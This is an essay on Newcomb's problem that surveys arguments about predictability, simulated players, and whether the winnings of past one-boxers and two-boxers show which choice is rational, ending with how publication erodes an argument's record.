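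The person copies the predictor's final answer and then acts against it, so the predictor can't succeed by expecting him to do the opposite of what it first predicted. He can work out that reversal and any further ones. Scriven did not think this refuted determinism, because after the person had made the choice, somebody could still explain it exactly.

Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that the argument tacitly assumes that both the predictor and the person avoiding prediction can finish their calculations. If the predictor doesn't finish, its failure shows only that it needed more computing power, and if the person doesn't finish, he never learns what to avoid. But each is calculating what the other will calculate, so how much work each must do depends on how much the other does.

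A simple case shows how this can make it impossible for both to finish. Suppose each needs at least one more step than the other has. If the predictor has p steps and the avoider has a, then:

- The predictor finishes only if p ≥ a + 1.
- The avoider finishes only if a ≥ p + 1.

Adding the two conditions gives p + a ≥ p + a + 2, which is impossible. If the predictor has 100 steps and the avoider 99, the predictor finishes and its prediction is correct. If the avoider has 101 steps instead, the predictor must guess, and the avoider can work out the guess.

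Lewis and Richardson grant that for any predictor there could be someone it can't predict. Scriven wanted the stronger conclusion that there could be someone no predictor can predict. He could reach it by imagining an avoider who calculates for as long as he needs to. But then the predictor could do the same, and unless both can finish, neither would ever stop. Lewis and Richardson deny that anyone could calculate endlessly, even in principle.

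I think this reply succeeds, and it matters for a player who hopes to outthink a predictor. In Newcomb's problem, she has plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, but she can't infer that she can do more calculation than it did. In Neal's account of prediction by simulation, the predictor simulates the player's future thoughts faster than she will think them.

Even if Scriven were right, his argument would not apply to Newcomb's problem, because the player doesn't meet his second condition. She would want to falsify a prediction of one-boxing, because taking both boxes would get her an extra $1,000. But falsifying a prediction of two-boxing would cost her the only $1,000 available. A player who knows the prediction and wants money takes both boxes either way, so the predictor can safely expect two-boxing. The traveller in Death in Damascus is much closer to Scriven's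 avoider, because whichever city Death has written down, he would rather be in the other.

### Is the problem itself incoherent?

In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) find a regress in the description of Newcomb's problem. The player believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. Maitzen and Wilson ask in which circumstances she will take them. If she didn't believe there was such a prediction, she would obviously take both boxes, so the circumstances must be those in which she does believe it. But a full description of that belief again includes the phrase "how many boxes she will take", so the same question arises again.

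You could stop the regress by letting the phrase mean "two boxes", but then the player believes that the opaque box is empty, and the case for taking both is trivial. Maitzen and Wilson conclude that a proper description of the problem would be infinitely long, so nobody can understand the problem, let alone solve it.

This would follow only if the player had no other way to identify the choice being predicted. But she can think of it as the choice that the person in this room will make at noon. This short description identifies the choice even though she also has beliefs about the prediction. Maitzen and Wilson reject "Those circumstances!" as an answer because it leaves the circumstances undescribed. But people often understand references to things they cannot fully describe. The notice "Everyone who reads this notice must sign it" refers to itself, and readers know what to do. The participants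 in Shafir and Tversky's experiment also made their choices after finite instructions. Maitzen and Wilson could answer that the participants only seemed to understand, but they would need evidence of confusion other than the regress.

Maitzen and Wilson also consider a version without prediction, in which the player just accepts that the million is probably there if she takes one box and probably not there if she takes both. They reply that a rational player gives one-boxing a probability of zero unless she accepts these conditional probabilities. But a probability conditional on one-boxing is defined only if she gives one-boxing a probability above zero. This circularity is a problem only for a player who starts out certain that she will take both boxes. An undecided player gives each act a probability above zero from the start, and she can base the conditional probabilities on the predictor's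 record.

Their argument also leads them to say that nobody really understands the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. They claim that a rational player cooperates only if she believes the other player will, so each player's payoff depends on what the other believes about her beliefs, and so on without end. But the rational players they describe would defect even if they expected cooperation, so they don't need to trace these beliefs. Even in games where players do act on predictions of one another, a regress need not prevent them from reaching a decision. *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post, points out that two players in a symmetrical dilemma can stop the regress by expecting each other to reason alike and reach the same conclusion. In Newcomb's problem, the player already knows from the rules how the predictor behaves.

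Slezak agrees that Newcomb's problem has no right answer, but he thinks that Maitzen and Wilson have mistaken the symptom for the cause. He compares the predictor to Descartes' demon, except that it thwarts our choices rather than our beliefs. On his analysis, the player chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts, and the demon predicts whatever the player chooses, so the player chooses the opposite of whatever she chooses. This resembles the Liar paradox, "This sentence is false." Slezak holds that such a sentence causes trouble because it is perfectly intelligible.

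The contradiction comes from the assumption that the player does the opposite of what the demon predicts. Nothing in Newcomb's problem requires that. A player could respond to a known prediction in any of four ways:

| If the prediction is one box, she takes | If the prediction is two boxes, she takes | Predictions that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | One box |
| Two | Two | Two boxes |
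| One | Two | Either |
| Two | One | Neither |

A predictor can be right about committed one-boxers and committed two-boxers, who are in the first two rows. Slezak's formula describes only a player in the last row. She could carry out her plan only if she knew the prediction, which she doesn't know in the standard game. Neal notes that such a player is possible if the boxes are transparent, and that no prediction about her could be correct. Slezak's analysis, like his objection to Burgess's plan, therefore applies only to players who are trying to outwit the predictor.

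Slezak also proposes a way to run the problem in a laboratory. Electrodes on the scalp can detect brain activity about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer could use that signal to fill the opaque box. Neal objects that half a second leaves no time to deliberate after the prediction. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is paradoxical in the same way as the Liar, since nobody can build a contradiction. Slezak might answer that the paradox lies in the player's attempt to include a prediction of her own choice in her deliberation. But a player who compares what each act would pay under each possible prediction doesn't need to predict her own choice.

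### Every predictor fails at something

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), David Wolpert and Gregory Benford cite Wolpert's proof that every prediction algorithm must fail on at least one task. For example, suppose someone connects a lamp to an algorithm's output so that the lamp lights up if the algorithm predicts "off" and stays dark if it predicts "on". The algorithm can't predict the lamp's state correctly, however much information it has about the wiring.

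A second algorithm that has no connection to the lamp could predict it perfectly. So although every algorithm fails on some task, there need not be a task on which they all fail. To show that the predictor fails on you, you would have to show that you are connected to its output as the lamp is, meaning that you know its prediction and do the opposite. Otherwise, the task it must fail on may be predicting a lamp, and it may still predict every player correctly. Wolpert and Benford say that the result does not resolve Newcomb's paradox. Izolda Takács argues that an omniscient predictor can't exist, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to be good at predicting one kind of choice.

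Another resolution, from Wolpert and Benford, is that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, you set the probability of each choice, and the predictor sets how its forecast varies with your choice. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and you set the probability of each choice independently of the forecast. They prove that the two descriptions conflict if the predictor does better than chance, unless you are certain to make one particular choice. For example, if the predictor is 90% accurate and you are equally likely to take one box or two, you take one box 90% of the time when the forecast was one-boxing and 10% of the time when it was two-boxing, so your choice is not independent of the forecast.

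The two-boxer's game, as they describe it, assumes the weak form of the premise. Neal objects that this discards the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. He adds that the prediction can correlate with the choice even though the choice doesn't affect it. That is a good answer for anyone who follows the causal standard.

### A player who can run the predictor

Being able to out-calculate a predictor can also leave a player worse off. Writers on agent foundations, the theory of how an ideal reasoner would decide, discuss a case called "agent simulates predictor", which the forum user cousin_it presented in *Example decision theory problem*. The player is a computer program powerful enough to run the predictor and see its forecast. The predictor is too weak to run the player, but it understands in general terms how the player decides. Suppose the player follows the evidential standard.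 Then:

1. The player runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. Once it knows the forecast, neither choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. Taking both pays $1,000 more, so the player takes both.
3. The predictor can't carry out the player's calculation, but it can work out that any player who reasons this way will take both, whatever the forecast is. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
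4. The forecast that the player finds is "two boxes". It takes both and gets $1,000.

A similar player that could not run the predictor would still treat its own choice as evidence about the forecast. It would take one box, the predictor would expect that, and it would get $1,000,000. Using the extra power therefore costs the stronger player $999,000. Both sides can finish their calculations here because the predictor needs only a general argument about the player, and the player is not trying to prove the forecast wrong. Lewis and Richardson doubted that a predictor and an avoider could both finish theirs.

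The weak form of the premise is true here, and the player has excellent grounds for it because it has seen the forecast. But those grounds lead the predictor to leave the box empty. The stronger player could get the million by not running the predictor, or by taking one box whatever the forecast, but only if the predictor can work out that the player will do this. A player who looks at the forecast and still gets the million must therefore be like the one-boxers who would leave the thousand even if both boxes were transparent.

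LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a forum post about whether the problem is fair. I think it is fair in one important respect, because the predictor rewards any player it expects to take one box, however much computing power that player has. A follower of the causal standard can add that once the box was empty, the more powerful player was right to take both.

### A player who may be the simulation

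The predictor in that example doesn't simulate the player. A predictor that does may give even a follower of the causal standard a reason to take one box. Scott Aaronson made an early version of this argument in a blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). He imagines a player who remembers a childhood summer camp, a counsellor called Andrew and some hidden candy bars. She counts 27 letters in their names and decides to take one box because the number is odd. Since a choice could depend on any memory in this way, Aaronson argues that a reliable predictor must run a complete copy of the player. The player can't tell whether she is the original or the copy, so she should take one box.

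A commenter on Aaronson's post objected that the predictor might need to predict only a small part of the brain. The objection is sound for a moderately accurate predictor, which can base its predictions on bowling scores. Neal agrees with Aaronson about a predictor that is almost never wrong, because some players' choices may depend on whether they happen to remember something or whether a pencil breaks.

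Neal works out what follows on the causal standard. Suppose you know that the predictor simulates your thoughts, and you think it equally likely that you are the real player or the simulated one. If you are real, taking one box costs you $1,000. If you are simulated, the predictor has not yet filled the box, and your decision determines whether it puts the million there for the real player. Assuming you want the real player to have the money, the causal advantage of one-boxing is

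½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

This figure doesn't depend on how accurate the predictor is. On the evidential standard, the advantage is $999,000 multiplied by the accuracy, so both standards favour taking one box. The dominance argument fails in this case because its first premise, that your choice doesn't affect what is in the box, is false if you are the simulation. Neal finds it strange that earlier writers missed this. David Lewis, for example, described prediction using a replica without considering that he might be the replica.

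The argument requires you to care about the real player. If you would not care about her winnings once you learned you were the simulation, then only the possibility that you are real matters to you, and the causal standard recommends taking both boxes. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre, because you and she have nearly the same thoughts and you never know which one you are.

The argument also requires that a simulation could be conscious. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind consists in how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. If functionalism is false, a perfect simulation of your thinking might have no experiences. You would then know from having experiences that you are not the simulation, and Neal would treat the case like prediction by category, where he recommends taking both boxes. The simulation would reason the same way about being conscious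 and also choose both boxes, so you would find the opaque box empty, though on the causal standard that is no reason to take only one box.

However, the argument works even if the player isn't confident that functionalism is true. One-boxing has the higher causal value whenever the probability that she is the simulation is above 1 in 1,001. If she gives functionalism a probability of c, and would be sure she was real if it were false, her probability of being the simulation is c/2. She should therefore take one box as long as c is above about 0.2%. Few people who have thought about functionalism could honestly claim to be more than about 99.8% sure that it is false. She could more easily doubt that the predictor is running a simulation at all. Neal points out that quantum physics forbids a perfect copy of a person's physical state, and that nobody knows whether an imperfect copy would be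 good enough to predict her choice.

If the copies are imperfect, the predictor might run several and go by the majority. Neal calculates that with three independent simulations, the real player does best on average if she and the copies each take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. If only one copy takes both boxes, the majority doesn't change, and the real player sometimes collects the extra $1,000. Her expected winnings are $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if all of them always took one box. This gain depends on the player and her copies being able to choose differently, so it is a mistake to treat them as one person making a single choice.

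A predictor can follow a person's argument without simulating her whole mind, much as a logician can check a proof without knowing anything else about its author. If the predictor correctly anticipated that she would accept premise 2 of the outwitting argument and act on it, the premise would still be false. But the prediction would involve no conscious simulation of her, so she could be sure that she was the real player, and the causal case for taking both boxes would be unaffected.

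## What the winnings of past players measure

A player who can't work out what the predictor expected can still look at how earlier players did. The best-known case for one-boxing does this:

1. One-boxers leave with far more money, on average, than two-boxers.
2. A good argument about how to get money makes the people who use it richer than a bad one does.
3. So the argument for one box is better than the argument for two.

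Philosophers call this the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, after the taunt that Lewis used as a title. The first premise is true if the predictor can tell one-boxers from two-boxers. But it only describes how two groups of people fared, whereas the second premise is about what an argument causes. The conclusion follows only if the arguments made one group richer than the other.

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, warns against replacing premise 2 with the principle that a rational act has the highest expected return. One-boxing has the higher expected return only in the sense that its evidential value is higher, so the new premise would assume what two-boxers deny. Wells thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers are richer, and the proposed explanation is that they followed good advice while two-boxers followed bad advice.

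### A thousand players

Suppose 1,000 people have played. Half took one box, half took both, and the predictor was right about 90% of each group.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 one-boxers | 450 players with $1,000,000 each | 50 players with nothing | $900,000 |
| 500 two-boxers | 50 players with $1,001,000 each | 450 players with $1,000 each | $101,000 |

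On average, one-boxers won $799,000 more than two-boxers. But two-boxers won $1,000 more than one-boxers among players whose opaque box was full, and also among players whose opaque box was empty. Both results are possible because 90% of one-boxers found a full box and only 10% of two-boxers did. That difference gives one-boxers an average lead of $800,000, minus the $1,000 they left behind.

Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A hospital can have a better survival rate than another for both mild and severe cases, and still have a worse rate overall because it admits more of the severe ones.

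If you know only which choice a stranger made, you can estimate her winnings from the averages in the last column. Comparing the results within each column shows how much a player would have gained or lost by choosing differently with the same amounts in the boxes. Each one-boxer would have won $1,000 more by taking both boxes, so together they left $500,000 behind.

William Bamberger, an economist, drew this distinction in a letter that Gardner printed in 1974. He wrote that the one-boxer compares the average winnings of two groups of people instead of computing the alternative payoffs "for a given individual". Nozick noted that hardly any other two-boxer had tried to say where the one-boxers went wrong.

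However, Nozick saw that the distinction doesn't settle the dispute. To compute one player's alternative payoffs, you need the probability that her box is full, and the two sides disagree about whether to use a different probability for each choice. A one-boxer can accept every figure in the table and point out that she doesn't know which column she is in. A two-boxer will answer that she doesn't need to know, since two-boxing pays more in both columns.

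### Two trials

Medical researchers face a similar difficulty when patients choose their own treatments, and they deal with it by assigning treatments at random. In a thought experiment, arguments could be assigned at random too, and everyone would act on the argument she received.

In the first trial, the predictor examines the players and fills the boxes. A lottery that it could not predict then gives half the players the argument for one box and the other half the argument for two. Since the lottery has nothing to do with what is in the boxes, both groups find the million about equally often. If the million is there for 40% of each group, the one-box group averages $400,000 and the two-box group $401,000, and the two-box group's $1,000 lead is the same at any other percentage.

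In the second trial, the lottery comes first. The predictor then examines the players to detect which argument each has accepted, and is correct for 90% of each group. The one-box group averages $900,000 and the two-box group $101,000. These are the same averages as in the table, but here they can't be due to an earlier difference between the groups, so the one-box group is richer because it received the one-box argument.

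One trial measures the effect of receiving an argument after the prediction, and the other the effect of receiving it before. Some of Gardner's correspondents planned to settle on one box while the predictor was still observing them, but would take both if it had predicted their choice before they had ever considered the problem.

A one-boxer can object that the first trial has no reliable predictor. Because of the lottery, the predictor is right about only half the players, so their choices are no evidence about their boxes, and two-boxing is also better by the evidential standard. In Gallow's dialogue, Erica similarly complains that asking how a different strategy would have done with the same boxes means comparing a predictable player with an unpredictable one. The causal theorist can accept this description. She wants to know what the choice itself adds, and a trial can isolate that only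 by breaking the link between the choice and whatever led to it.

The result of the second trial depends on how the predictor works. If it uses height and place of birth, giving people an argument beforehand won't change its predictions, and those given the two-box argument will again win $1,000 more. The record of past players could look the same whether or not the argument affects the predictions, so you can't tell from a record of 90% accuracy whether adopting the one-box argument early would have made you richer.

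Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, asks which experiment bears on rationality. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist, who varies the medicine and observes the disease. On his view, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to vary acts or decision theories. In either case, he argues, the experiment should start at the earliest point where the thing varied can have effects. For an act, that is the moment of choice, when the boxes' contents are already fixed, so two-boxing does better by $1,000. A person can adopt a decision theory much earlier. If she does so before an accurate prediction, Greene expects theories that recommend one-boxing to do far better.

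Greene prefers to vary decision theories because he finds it odd for rationality to be a hindrance. If two people have the same goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the more rational one should tend to do better. Varying theories also avoids the mistake of judging choices simply by who fares best. In the smoking example, people who abstain get less cancer, but neither Susan's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion. Either one affects only how much she enjoys herself, so she should smoke.

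Greene's method gives a less comfortable result when both boxes are transparent. People who would leave the thousand after seeing the million do best, so the method favours their theory over both causal and evidential decision theory. It also makes the right choice depend on when the predictor made its prediction. If that was before the player was born, no theory she adopts can influence it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case might test whatever produced the player, but not her own rationality.

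A causal theorist can accept the result of the second trial and still take both boxes. She would gladly have become a one-boxer before the prediction, just as she would have bought shares before their price rose. Greene needs the further claim that if a theory was worth adopting before the prediction, it is rational to act on it afterwards, which two-boxers deny.

### Rewarded irrationality

Gibbard and Harper gave the standard causal reply in 1978. If someone predicts behaviour well and rewards people for irrational choices he expects them to make, irrational people will end up richer, but their wealth doesn't show that they chose well. Lewis judged the dispute a standoff in 1981.

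Greene rejects the claim that the predictor rewards irrationality. It rewards people it expects to take one box, whatever it thinks of their reasons. Two-boxers should instead accept that rational players end up worse off in this game. This correction does little to weaken their position, since their reply requires only that the player's choice has no influence on what is in the box.

Gibbard and Harper also pointed out that one-boxers don't always treat riches as a sign of rationality. In Gallow's version of their example, Erica played with two transparent boxes. She saw that one was empty, so she took both and got $1,000. Another player, Fred, saw $1 million in one box, took only that box and left $1,000 behind. Erica thinks Fred chose badly, although he won a thousand times as much as she did.

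Erica answers that she and Fred knew different things, so they weren't making the same choice. Winnings are a guide to rationality only among players with the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. Schwarz illustrates why some such restriction is needed with a dinner for decision theorists. Those with a record of endorsing causal decision theory choose from a five-star menu, while their opponents choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better because they were given better options, so their meals are no evidence for their theory.

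Erica's restriction excludes Fred but not Chloe, who had the same evidence as Erica before Chloe took both boxes. But it also makes the argument from success less independent of the theory it is meant to support, because comparing the average winnings of people who share your evidence but choose differently is very close to comparing evidential values.

### A bet that evidential reasoners seem to lose

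Lewis regretted that causal theorists had no game in which they could use the taunt against their opponents. Arntzenius proposed one in which the New York Yankees beat the Boston Red Sox in 90% of their games, and you must bet on one team before each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, a perfect predictor tells you whether you will win or lose, but not which team will win.

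| | Told "you will win" | Told "you will lose" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | +$1, in 90% of games | −$2, in 10% of games | +$0.70 |
| Bet on the Red Sox | +$2, in 10% of games | −$1, in 90% of games | −$0.70 |

Whether you know that you will win or know that you will lose, the evidential standard recommends the Red Sox, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. An evidential reasoner therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius argued that a causal reasoner bets on the Yankees every time and gains an average of 70 cents a game, provided she has no beliefs about which bet she will make.

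Arif Ahmed and Huw Price replied that this mixes two points of view, as Wells explains. Before the announcement, betting on the Yankees has the better average return, and the evidential standard recommends it. After the announcement, the standard recommends the Red Sox, but the relevant comparison is then with people who heard the same news. Those who bet on the Red Sox did better both among people told that they would win and among people told that they would lose. At both points, the standard recommends the bet that the player expects to do better.

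Wells accepts this reply and adds that the causal reasoner has a problem too. Suppose she learns that she will lose and knows that she usually bets on the Yankees. She should then expect the Red Sox to win, so the Red Sox look like the better bet. But if she becomes confident that she will bet on the Red Sox, the Yankees look better. Her situation resembles Death in Damascus, so she can't foresee that she will always bet on the Yankees. Both players would pay a small fee to silence the predictor for the whole series.

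### Whether the players had the same opportunities

Wells uses a game he calls Bluecomb to explain the mistake in the original argument from success. An observer looks at your eyes and puts the million in the opaque box if it judges them blue. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. One-boxers will then be much richer, but only because of their eye colour, and each of them still wastes $1,000. Wells thinks the wealth of one-boxers in Newcomb's problem has the same kind of explanation if the predictor goes by a feature of the brain that they tend to have. Only people with that feature get the opportunity to win a million.

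Bluecomb differs from Newcomb's problem because a player knows the colour of her eyes, so taking one box gives her no new evidence about what the observer saw. As Wells notes, the evidential standard therefore recommends two-boxing in Bluecomb. In Newcomb's problem she doesn't know whether she has the feature, and taking one box is evidence that she does. Bluecomb shows that the richer group need not have chosen better, but a one-boxer can reply that she meant to compare only people who knew no more than she does about their chances.

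Bales argues that this leaves the two sides deadlocked. On his account, a comparison of winnings is fair only if the players' circumstances differ only in their choices and in what those choices make a difference to. If "make a difference" means "cause", comparing one-boxers with two-boxers is unfair, because neither group caused the difference in what their boxes contained. If it means "provide evidence", the contents count as something the choices made a difference to, and the comparison is fair. So the argument from winnings succeeds only for someone who has already rejected the causal standard.

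Chloe judges players by the wealth they create. She compares a one-boxer to an heir, whose fortune doesn't prove that he invests wisely. But her rule has a drawback when applied to other games. Suppose you may take only one of two envelopes, X or Y, and a predictor that is 90% reliable has predicted your choice. Y holds $20. X holds $100 if the predictor expected you to take Y, and nothing if it expected you to take X.

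- If Chloe takes X, she expects to get $10 on average, when Y would have given her $20. She loses $10 by her choice.
- If she takes Y, she gets $20, when X would have given her $90 on average. She loses $70 by her choice.

Chloe takes X because it wastes less, although she expects to get half as much as Erica, who takes Y. In Newcomb's problem, Chloe could at least say that nobody with her box could have done better, but here she expects she would have done better with the other envelope. Counting created wealth gives a clear reason for two-boxing, but it makes the taunt harder to answer in this game.

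### A fair game for both sides

Wells also describes a game in which a fair coin decides, for every player, whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill that the player must pay. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. Paying wastes the $3,000, since it doesn't change what is in the box.

After the toss, a predictor forecasts whether you will pay the $3,000, and then sets a light:

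- If the box holds the cheque and you are expected to take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the bill and you are expected to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to decide.

You can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking. The table shows the average results, before any fee, when the predictor is always right.

| | Light on | Light off | All players |
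|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $3,000 for the box | $3,000 | −$3,667 | −$2,000 |
| Take it for free | $2,667 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the light is on. If you pay, the predictor expected you to, and the box must hold the cheque because the light would be off if it held the bill. If you take the box for free, there is a one-third chance that it holds the bill. Paying therefore has the higher evidential value by $333, as it does when the light is off. But payers do worse overall because they see the light on in only a quarter of their games, while people who take the box for free see it on in three quarters.

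An evidential reasoner can foresee that she will pay the $3,000 if she looks at the light, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 a game on average. A causal reasoner looks at the light, ignores it, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a game on average. Wells suggests "why ya poor?" as a taunt for causal theorists to use in return.

Ahmed and Price's reply to Arntzenius doesn't help here, because the evidential reasoner knows from the start that she will end up poorer than the causal reasoner, and no later announcement changes what is being compared. She might say that she loses only because she can't commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells answers that the causal reasoner can't commit either, yet does better. That answer is persuasive, because a limitation both players share can't explain the difference in their winnings.

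This is a serious objection to the evidential standard, but not to every argument for one-boxing. If you vary decision theories, as Greene proposes, the best ones for this game lead people to look at the light and take the box for free. The same approach can recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor fills the box based on its prediction.

### Envying another player's choice

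Eliezer Yudkowsky ties rationality much more closely to success. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* he holds that "Rational agents should WIN", and that people should revise their idea of a reasonable decision if reasonable people predictably lose. Like Greene, he denies that the predictor rewards irrationality. He can imagine a being that rewards people for having a certain gene, or one that rewards only those who choose an option because it comes last in the alphabet, but he thinks Newcomb's predictor does neither.

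Yudkowsky responds to a dialogue by Joyce in which Rachel takes the thousand dollars and Irene refuses it. Rachel admits she wishes she were the kind of person who refuses. Joyce holds that Rachel can consistently wish this and still take the money, because she is wishing for Irene's options without endorsing Irene's choice. Yudkowsky replies that the only difference between Irene's options and Rachel's is a disposition to choose differently. In his view, people shouldn't claim to be more rational than someone while envying only that person's choice.

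This is right about a predictor that responds to how people are disposed to choose. It is less convincing about one that predicts from birthplace, since Rachel might then envy Irene's birthplace. Even when only the disposition matters, Rachel can distinguish having had the disposition yesterday from acting on it today. She envies Irene for having had it yesterday, because that would have put the million in her own account. If she refused the thousand now, she would be acting like Irene but would not get the million.

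Yudkowsky also warns against explaining away every failure as bad luck in one's opportunities, since someone who jumps off cliffs could complain that people who stay at the top have an unfair advantage. *Newcomb University* parodies the causal reply similarly. Its expert on avoiding shocks puts his fingers into devices that look like electrical outlets and gets shocked, while children, animals and first-year students leave the devices alone and stay safe. When he learns that the outlets on another floor are ordinary ones, he stops putting his fingers in those. The joke depends on how foolish he looks, but the distinction he draws is real. Jumping off a cliff or touching an ordinary outlet causes the injury, whereas taking both boxes doesn't empty either of them.

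Yudkowsky's other question is harder for a two-boxer to dismiss. He asks whether you would spend an extra hour looking for a good argument for one-boxing if you were confident that you would find one, accept it and then find the million. He thinks this would be a strange use of reasoning, because people normally reason to discover the best choice, not to justify one they have already picked. A successful search would count on the evidential standard as a sign that the million is in the box, but on the causal standard the search is worthwhile only if the predictor has not yet examined you.

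### How to make any decision theory lose

If a good decision theory is one whose followers always do at least as well as everyone else, there may be no good decision theories. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes how to construct a counterexample to any given theory, in the form of a game. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box is empty if the theory permits taking it in this game, and holds $2,000 if the theory forbids it. You know these rules and may take only one box.

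- If the theory permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000.
- If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000.
- If it permits both, the opaque box is empty. A follower may still take it, so she can end up with less than someone whose theory always recommends the transparent box.

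A follower in the first case might reason that her theory forbids taking the opaque box, so the box must be full and she should take it. But if her theory allowed that reasoning, it would permit taking the opaque box, which would then be empty. Adding an exception for this game doesn't help either, because the recipe also works on the amended theory.

The game avoids two common complaints about Newcomb's problem. Nobody has to predict the player, because setting up the boxes only requires working out what the theory permits. The boxes also have the same contents for everyone, so the winners had no better opportunities than the losers.

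*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a forum post, describes a similar game for timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. The predictor simulates a follower of timeless decision theory and fills the second box based on the simulated player's choice. The theory's followers have to leave the thousand to get the million, while someone with a different theory can take both sums. The post raises the possibility that such games unfairly reward an inferior theory, and notes that causal theorists say the same about Newcomb's problem.

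Skalse considers this reply about his own game and finds it hard to support with a principle. Every player has a better choice available, and what she gets depends only on which box she takes, not on the theory she holds. Greene's test excludes games whose conditions for reward essentially refer to the player's own theory. Skalse's game mentions a particular theory but pays all players by the same rule, so it is not clear that the test excludes it.

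Another response is that players with different theories aren't facing the same problem. They see the same boxes and would get the same results from the same acts, but players who know which theory they follow can predict their own choices, so they assign different probabilities to what they will do. Skalse thinks this response could work, but it would also rule out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer and a two-boxer who know their own theories can each work out what the predictor probably expected, so they too have different beliefs when they choose. Anyone who answers Skalse this way can't also use those players' winnings to show that one chose better than the other.

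One could instead say that a theory is right to recommend the transparent box even though followers of other theories win more. If it recommended the opaque box, its own followers would get nothing instead of $1,000. But a player with a different theory seems right to take the opaque box and collect $2,000. The rational choice would then depend on which theory you already follow, and Skalse suspects that this amounts to saying that the two players face different problems after all.

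Greene also suspects that no theory does best in every suitable experiment, so he would judge a theory by its results in the decision problems under study. Which theory does best can then depend on the problems. Someone who expects to meet many predictors like Newcomb's has a reason to adopt a one-boxing theory before they examine her, but a long series of games like Wells's coin toss would favour the causal standard over the evidential one.

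## Whether past success still counts once an argument is widely known

Greene's proposal to judge decision theories by their results requires results to examine, which a new argument doesn't have. A widely used argument has a record, but by the time that record has built up, the predictor may also have heard of the argument and become better at anticipating the people it persuades. The record may therefore come from conditions that no longer hold.

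For past results to show what the next player can expect, all of these must hold:

- The predictor uses the same method on her as on the earlier players.
- She resembles those players in whatever the method detects.
- The argument is about as well known now as it was when they used it.

The last condition can fail even when the predictor's method stays the same. For example, a predictor that asks every player which arguments she has heard will start to get different answers once an argument appears in print.

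### Before and after publication

Suppose someone thinks of an argument for two-boxing and tells only a few friends, so the predictor doesn't know about it. The predictor predicts two-boxing for 55% of players, regardless of what they will choose. A player who uses the argument then has a 45% chance of finding the million, so she averages $451,000. Later the argument appears in a popular book, and the predictor begins predicting two-boxing for 95% of the people who use it. Their average falls to $1,000 + 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $51,000.

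Now suppose the record contains 900 early users and 100 late ones. Their combined average is

(900 × $451,000 + 100 × $51,000) / 1,000 = $411,000

If the next user takes this as a forecast, she will expect about eight times as much as she should. The last ten results are a better guide. If at least nine of those ten users found the opaque box empty, she should suspect that something has changed, because at the old rate that would happen only about 2% of the time. But there are few results soon after publication, and the argument may become even better known as more come in.

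On the evidential standard, what she should do also depends on how often one-boxers find the million. Before publication they find it 45% of the time, like everyone else. After publication, the rate depends on what the predictor can detect.

| | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication | $450,000 | $451,000 |
| After, if the predictor detects who accepts the argument | $950,000 | $51,000 |
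| After, if it detects only who has read the argument | $50,000 | $51,000 |

In the middle row, the predictor is also right about 95% of the readers who reject the argument and take one box. In the bottom row, it expects two-boxing from 95% of all readers, persuaded or not. Publication therefore makes two-boxing the worse choice by the evidential standard only if the predictor can tell which readers the argument persuaded. Two-boxers average $51,000 in both cases, so a player can't tell which case she is in unless she also knows how readers who took one box fared.

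Combining early and late results can make the wrong choice look better. Suppose the transparent box holds $100,000, the predictor detects who accepts the argument, and the record covers 1,000 one-boxers and 1,000 two-boxers, with 900 early players and 100 late players in each group. Two-boxers could average $510,000 overall and one-boxers $500,000, even though among late players two-boxers average $150,000 and one-boxers $950,000.

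Under the causal standard, players should take both boxes before and after publication, because each player gets $1,000 more by doing so, whatever the predictor expected. Publication, not two-boxing, cost the argument's users the $400,000. If the argument's inventor cares about players whom the predictor has yet to examine, she has a causal reason to keep it secret, but even after it is published she has no causal reason to stop using it.

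### Published stock-market strategies

Something similar happens to strategies for choosing shares. *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016) examined 97 variables that earlier studies had found to predict share returns. Compared with their returns in the period the original study covered, portfolios based on these variables earned 26% less outside that period and 58% less after publication.

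Some of the original findings were probably luck, since researchers who test many variables will find some that fit past returns by chance. Such patterns should disappear outside the original data whether or not anyone has read about them. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% as the most that luck could explain. They attribute the other 32 percentage points to investors who traded on the published research. McLean explained to Fortune (2012) that this trading brings prices closer to the shares' fundamental values, which makes the strategy less profitable.

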